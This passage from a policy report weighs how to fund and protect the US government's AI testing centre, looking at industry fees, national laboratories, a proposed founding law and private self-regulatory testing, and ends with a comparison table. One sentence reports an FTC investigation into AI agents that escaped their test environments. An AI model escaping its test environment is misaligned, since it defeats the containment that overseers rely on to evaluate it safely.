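The Patent Office gets its spending authority in the same bill as NIST. In its draft for fiscal 2027, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) would let the office spend $5.16 billion and expects fees to cover all of it. NIST's research account would get $1 billion from general revenue.

Congress still controls the fee money. If the Patent Office collects less than $5.16 billion, its budget shrinks to match. If it collects more, the extra goes into a reserve fund, which the office can spend only after submitting a spending plan and following the procedure for reprogramming. Between the early 1990s and 2011, Congress kept roughly $1 billion of patent fees for other purposes. A 2011 law created the reserve fund to stop this, but the office still lost access to about $148 million in the government-wide cuts of 2013.

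Fees help most with timing. The Patent Office stayed open throughout the 2025 shutdown on fees it had saved. But its examiners are civil servants, and in early 2025 it had more than 800,000 applications that nobody had started to examine.

The best evidence on what fees can achieve comes from drug regulation. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products, and the agency has promised to meet deadlines in return. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) found that the FDA used the money to hire reviewers, and that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

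The effect on safety is less clear. GAO found that companies withdrew a higher share of new drugs for safety reasons after 1992, but the size of the difference depended on which years it compared. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the estimate has a very wide margin of error because there were so few withdrawals. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster approval saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs took away at most about 56,000.

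So the fees probably did more good than harm, but the public gains less from a fast AI test than from a fast drug approval. A patient may die waiting for a medicine, whereas a month's wait for a chatbot mostly hurts the company. A tester who rushed to meet a deadline could also miss something serious.

Fees also affect what an agency works on. Until 2002, the FDA could not spend fee money on monitoring drugs after approval, because the original agreement was about speeding up drug reviews. An AI tester with a similar agreement might have plenty of money to test models before release and none to check models already in use.

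Patents provide more direct evidence that payment can affect decisions. The Patent Office earns more when it grants a patent, because the owner then pays to keep it in force. *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2013) found that after the office came to depend on fees, it granted patents more readily to the kinds of applicant whose patents would bring in the most money. An AI tester should therefore charge the same whether a model does well or badly.

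The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids that problem by charging more than $300 an hour for its time, plus a yearly fee for each reactor. The law requires it to recover nearly all of its budget this way. But under hourly billing, applicants pay more when the reviewer is slow or still learning. In 2024 Congress ordered a lower rate for companies developing advanced reactors and left taxpayers to cover the difference. Congress still sets the commission's budget each year, even though the industry repays most of it.

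NIST already charges companies for calibrating instruments and for reference materials, and a long-standing law lets it put the payments towards the cost of the work. It might be able to bill a developer for an AI test on the same basis, but only if the developer asked for the test.

Charging developers for tests would work poorly while testing is voluntary, because a company could avoid the fee by not offering its model. A compulsory yearly levy on every large developer would be better, but it would need an act of Congress. If the five companies that have agreements with the centre split the $27 million NIST wants for 2027 equally, each would pay $5.4 million. They could easily afford it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to give Britain's biosecurity lab far more than that in credits.

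With only five payers, though, each would supply a fifth of the centre's income, and all five would have a say when the levy came up for renewal. Drug companies negotiate their fees with the FDA every five years, and the current agreement expires in September 2027. A levy fixed by formula, which the centre could spend on any model, would reduce the payers' influence. It would also let the centre test Chinese models whose developers pay nothing, and avoid the search for clients that distorted 18F's work.

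Congress might respond to a levy by cutting the centre's appropriation. Congress guarded against this at the FDA by letting it collect drug fees only while its ordinary funding stays above a minimum. Without that condition, a levy could leave the centre with the same $10 million and more funders to satisfy.

### Testing at the national laboratories

The Energy Department owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them, including Sandia, which a Honeywell subsidiary runs. Scientists at these 16 work for the contractors, so the $197,200 ceiling on most NIST salaries does not apply to them. The department still reviews the pay it reimburses, and the laboratories cannot offer shares, so an engineer at OpenAI would probably take a large pay cut to move to one.

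Buying is easier too, because the contractor uses its own purchasing system, which the department has to approve, and losing bidders generally cannot protest to GAO. The laboratories also own some of the world's largest supercomputers.

The national laboratories have already tested frontier models. Since 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic to find out what information its models can give about building them. The two also developed a filter to separate dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, which Anthropic reported was 96% accurate in early trials. Los Alamos worked with OpenAI on a test of whether a model helps people carry out biology experiments. OpenAI also agreed in 2025 to install a model on one of the laboratory's supercomputers.

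The national laboratories are hardest to replace in testing AI models for nuclear weapons risks. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. An engineer without the right clearance, whether at NIST or a private company, cannot lawfully see the material needed to judge a model's answers.

The Energy Department does not publish a separate budget for this testing. Sandia spends about $5 billion a year and employs about 17,000 people, which is roughly $300,000 per employee, including buildings and equipment. AI and weapons specialists surely cost more. If each cost $450,000 a year, $5 million would pay for 11. NIST's requested increase works out at about $642,000 per person-year, including equipment and contracts, so $450,000 is not obviously expensive.

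However, other agencies normally have to pay the laboratory's full costs, and sometimes a small federal charge on top. NIST's request includes only $579,000 for goods and services from other federal bodies, enough for little more than one specialist at that price. NIST could also draw on the $2.963 million for research contracts, but that money has to cover universities and testing companies too.

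A laboratory can also lose some of its freedom over time. The Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories (2015), which Congress set up, found that the Energy Department had come to supervise individual transactions when it should have been setting goals and judging results. Although contractors employ the staff, the Energy Secretary decides what the department pays the contractors to do. A White House that told NIST to stop publishing could give the Energy Department the same order, and fewer people would notice because so much of the laboratories' work is secret.

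The laboratories are more promising as partners for the centre than as substitutes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* suggests using Sandia, or the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, to help an industry standards body decide which national security risks to measure. The centre could do something similar, sending nuclear questions to Sandia and keeping routine hacking tests for itself.

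### A law for the US centre

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require the Commerce Secretary to maintain a testing centre inside NIST, so a later Secretary could not simply close it. According to the House record, Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June with four co-sponsors, including Democrat Valerie Foushee. The science committee approved it unanimously a week later.

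The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. It would let the Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal appointment and pay rules, at salaries up to the Vice President's official rate, about $292,000 in 2026. That is almost exactly the average base salary in OpenAI's 2025 visa filings. At that salary, the centre could compete for some senior engineers. Filling all 15 posts at the maximum would cost $4.4 million a year, or about $5.9 million with benefits.

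Fifteen posts would cover about half of the 29 scientific and technical staff NIST wants to add. Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered amendments to remove the cap and to raise the yearly sum to $100 million, then withdrew both because he did not yet know the right numbers. The committee's chairman also wanted a higher sum.

Even an authorisation of $100 million would only have permitted Congress to appropriate the money. The science committee can authorise a large sum without taking money from anything else. The appropriators have a fixed total, and the subcommittee that covers NIST must also fund NASA, the FBI and the Census Bureau from its share. In 2022, Congress authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, then appropriated about $9.1 billion. Supporters can cite an authorised figure when they ask for more money, but the centre's figure would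 be $20 million, which is less than the administration has already requested.

The bill also directs the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and to run classified and unclassified tests. It allows staff exchanges with similar bodies abroad, such as UK AISI, and lets the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The centre would not have the power to regulate or an exemption from purchasing law.

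The bill is weak on publication. It allows but does not require the director to publish an evaluation, and it bars the centre from releasing information that a developer has provided unless the developer consents. Trade secrets need protection, but the wording is broad. A company might argue that its model's answers during a test are information it provided, which would let it block the report. The centre could reply that its own staff produced the results. Congress could settle the matter by stating in the bill that test results belong to the centre.

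The bill also does not protect the director, who would have no fixed term. The Commerce Secretary would have to appoint a director within three months, which would have prevented the long vacancy that NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) described in November. But little in the bill would stop the White House from ordering another pause on public reports.

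A stronger law can protect an agency only in part, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows. Its founding law slowed its dismantling but could not make its leaders want to do the work. Congress created the bureau in 2010 and let it draw money from the Federal Reserve, outside the yearly appropriations. In February 2025, its acting director told staff to stop nearly all work and asked the Federal Reserve for no new money. When the administration then tried to dismiss most of the staff, a judge temporarily blocked the dismissals, partly because the law required the bureau to carry out certain duties.

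The centre's bill would also expire five years after becoming law. The expiry may matter less than it seems, because Congress spends more than $500 billion a year on programmes whose authorisations have expired.

The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill, which will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports that Democrats will take over the majority that month. The centre has support from both parties, so someone could well reintroduce the bill.

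In early June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft AI law that would authorise $100 million a year for the centre through fiscal 2029, according to FedScoop. That is five times the annual amount in the bill with unanimous committee support. But the draft would also override many state AI laws, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that civil society groups, unions and Democrats in Congress objected to that part. The centre's best chance of a large authorisation is therefore tied to one of the most disputed questions in AI policy.

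### Letting private bodies do the testing

In October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has no budget or legal authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February, to decide how the government should handle AI. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that it did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton is likely to let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own members, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article.

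The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July called for a body that would test the most powerful models before release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money, "in order to attract world-class technical talent" and pay for computing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

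His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body funded by its members, and it can set its own salaries and buy what it needs without following federal purchasing law. An AI version would avoid most of the limits that NIST faces.

But FINRA's power comes from the government. Most brokers have to join by law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies and oversee them, according to Fortune (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted federal oversight for their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI too, but that plan stalled inside the administration. They now hope to launch the body without it by early 2027 (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing and certify outside auditors,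 but nobody has said what it could do to a company that ignored its standards.

A small membership makes this harder. FINRA has thousands of members and can expel one with little effect on its budget. If an AI body expelled one of three founders, it could lose a third of its income and its access to that company's models. Rivals outside the group also have reason to worry, and the head of the Canadian company Cohere has accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

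There is still a good case for leaving most testing to private organisations and having government check them. These organisations can already pay enough to hire the right people, and several could compete to build better tests. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. The treatment of the centre in 2026 strengthens that argument.

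Private testers are not entirely safe from political pressure either. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating the non-profit tester METR along with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments. The investigation may be justified, but it shows that the government still has considerable power over outside testers.

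In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare testers who take money from AI companies to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the banks whose investments they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. Avani Desai, who runs a company that sells AI assessments, asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Desai's company could gain from stricter accreditation, but the question is fair.

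An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a different system. It assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

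The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something similar for AI, an independent body that would accredit and fund testers. Nguyen and colleagues would let industry pay for shared testing tools but keep its money away from the people who define what "safe" means. They would also tie each company's funding to guaranteed access for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

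The repeat measurements were an important part of the Gujarat system, but they are much harder to do for AI. A second team can put a probe in a chimney and read a number, but to repeat a hacking test it has to know whether the first tester gave the model suitable tools and enough time, and whether a low score reflects the model's ability or a poor setup.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of a regulator knowing too little about what it certifies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. After two crashes killed 346 people, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that the FAA had not known enough about the flight-control software involved to assess it independently.

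If private testers ran 40 full evaluations a year and the US centre repeated eight of them, the centre would spend $640,000 on computing instead of $3.2 million, at $80,000 each, the price of an ordinary test in the earlier example. It would also need fewer engineers and other experts, but nearly as wide a range of expertise. It would still need a hacker to check the hacking tests and a virologist to check the biology tests, and both would have to be good enough to find mistakes that other specialists had missed.

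Better tools could reduce the work. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who set up the centre under its former name, warns that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to check it, and calls for public, standardised tests. If every tester used the same software and kept full records, the centre could rerun a test in days. It would still have to pay people to update the tests, because models soon become too capable for them.

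The table compares the four designs with the centre's present position. The entries for a founding law follow the June bill.

| Design | Amount of money | Timing | Pay | Purchasing | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry fees | Eased, up to a limit set by Congress | Partly eased, if the tester can save fees | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged, with added pressure from the companies |
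| National laboratories | Unchanged; a client still has to pay | Partly eased, once a client has committed money | Eased, but still below AI companies | Eased | Unchanged |
| Founding law | Unchanged until Congress appropriates more | Unchanged | Eased for up to 15 experts | Unchanged | Partly eased; closing the centre is harder, silencing it is not |
| Private or self-regulatory testing | Eased while companies keep paying | Eased | Eased | Eased | Mostly eased, but companies gain control |
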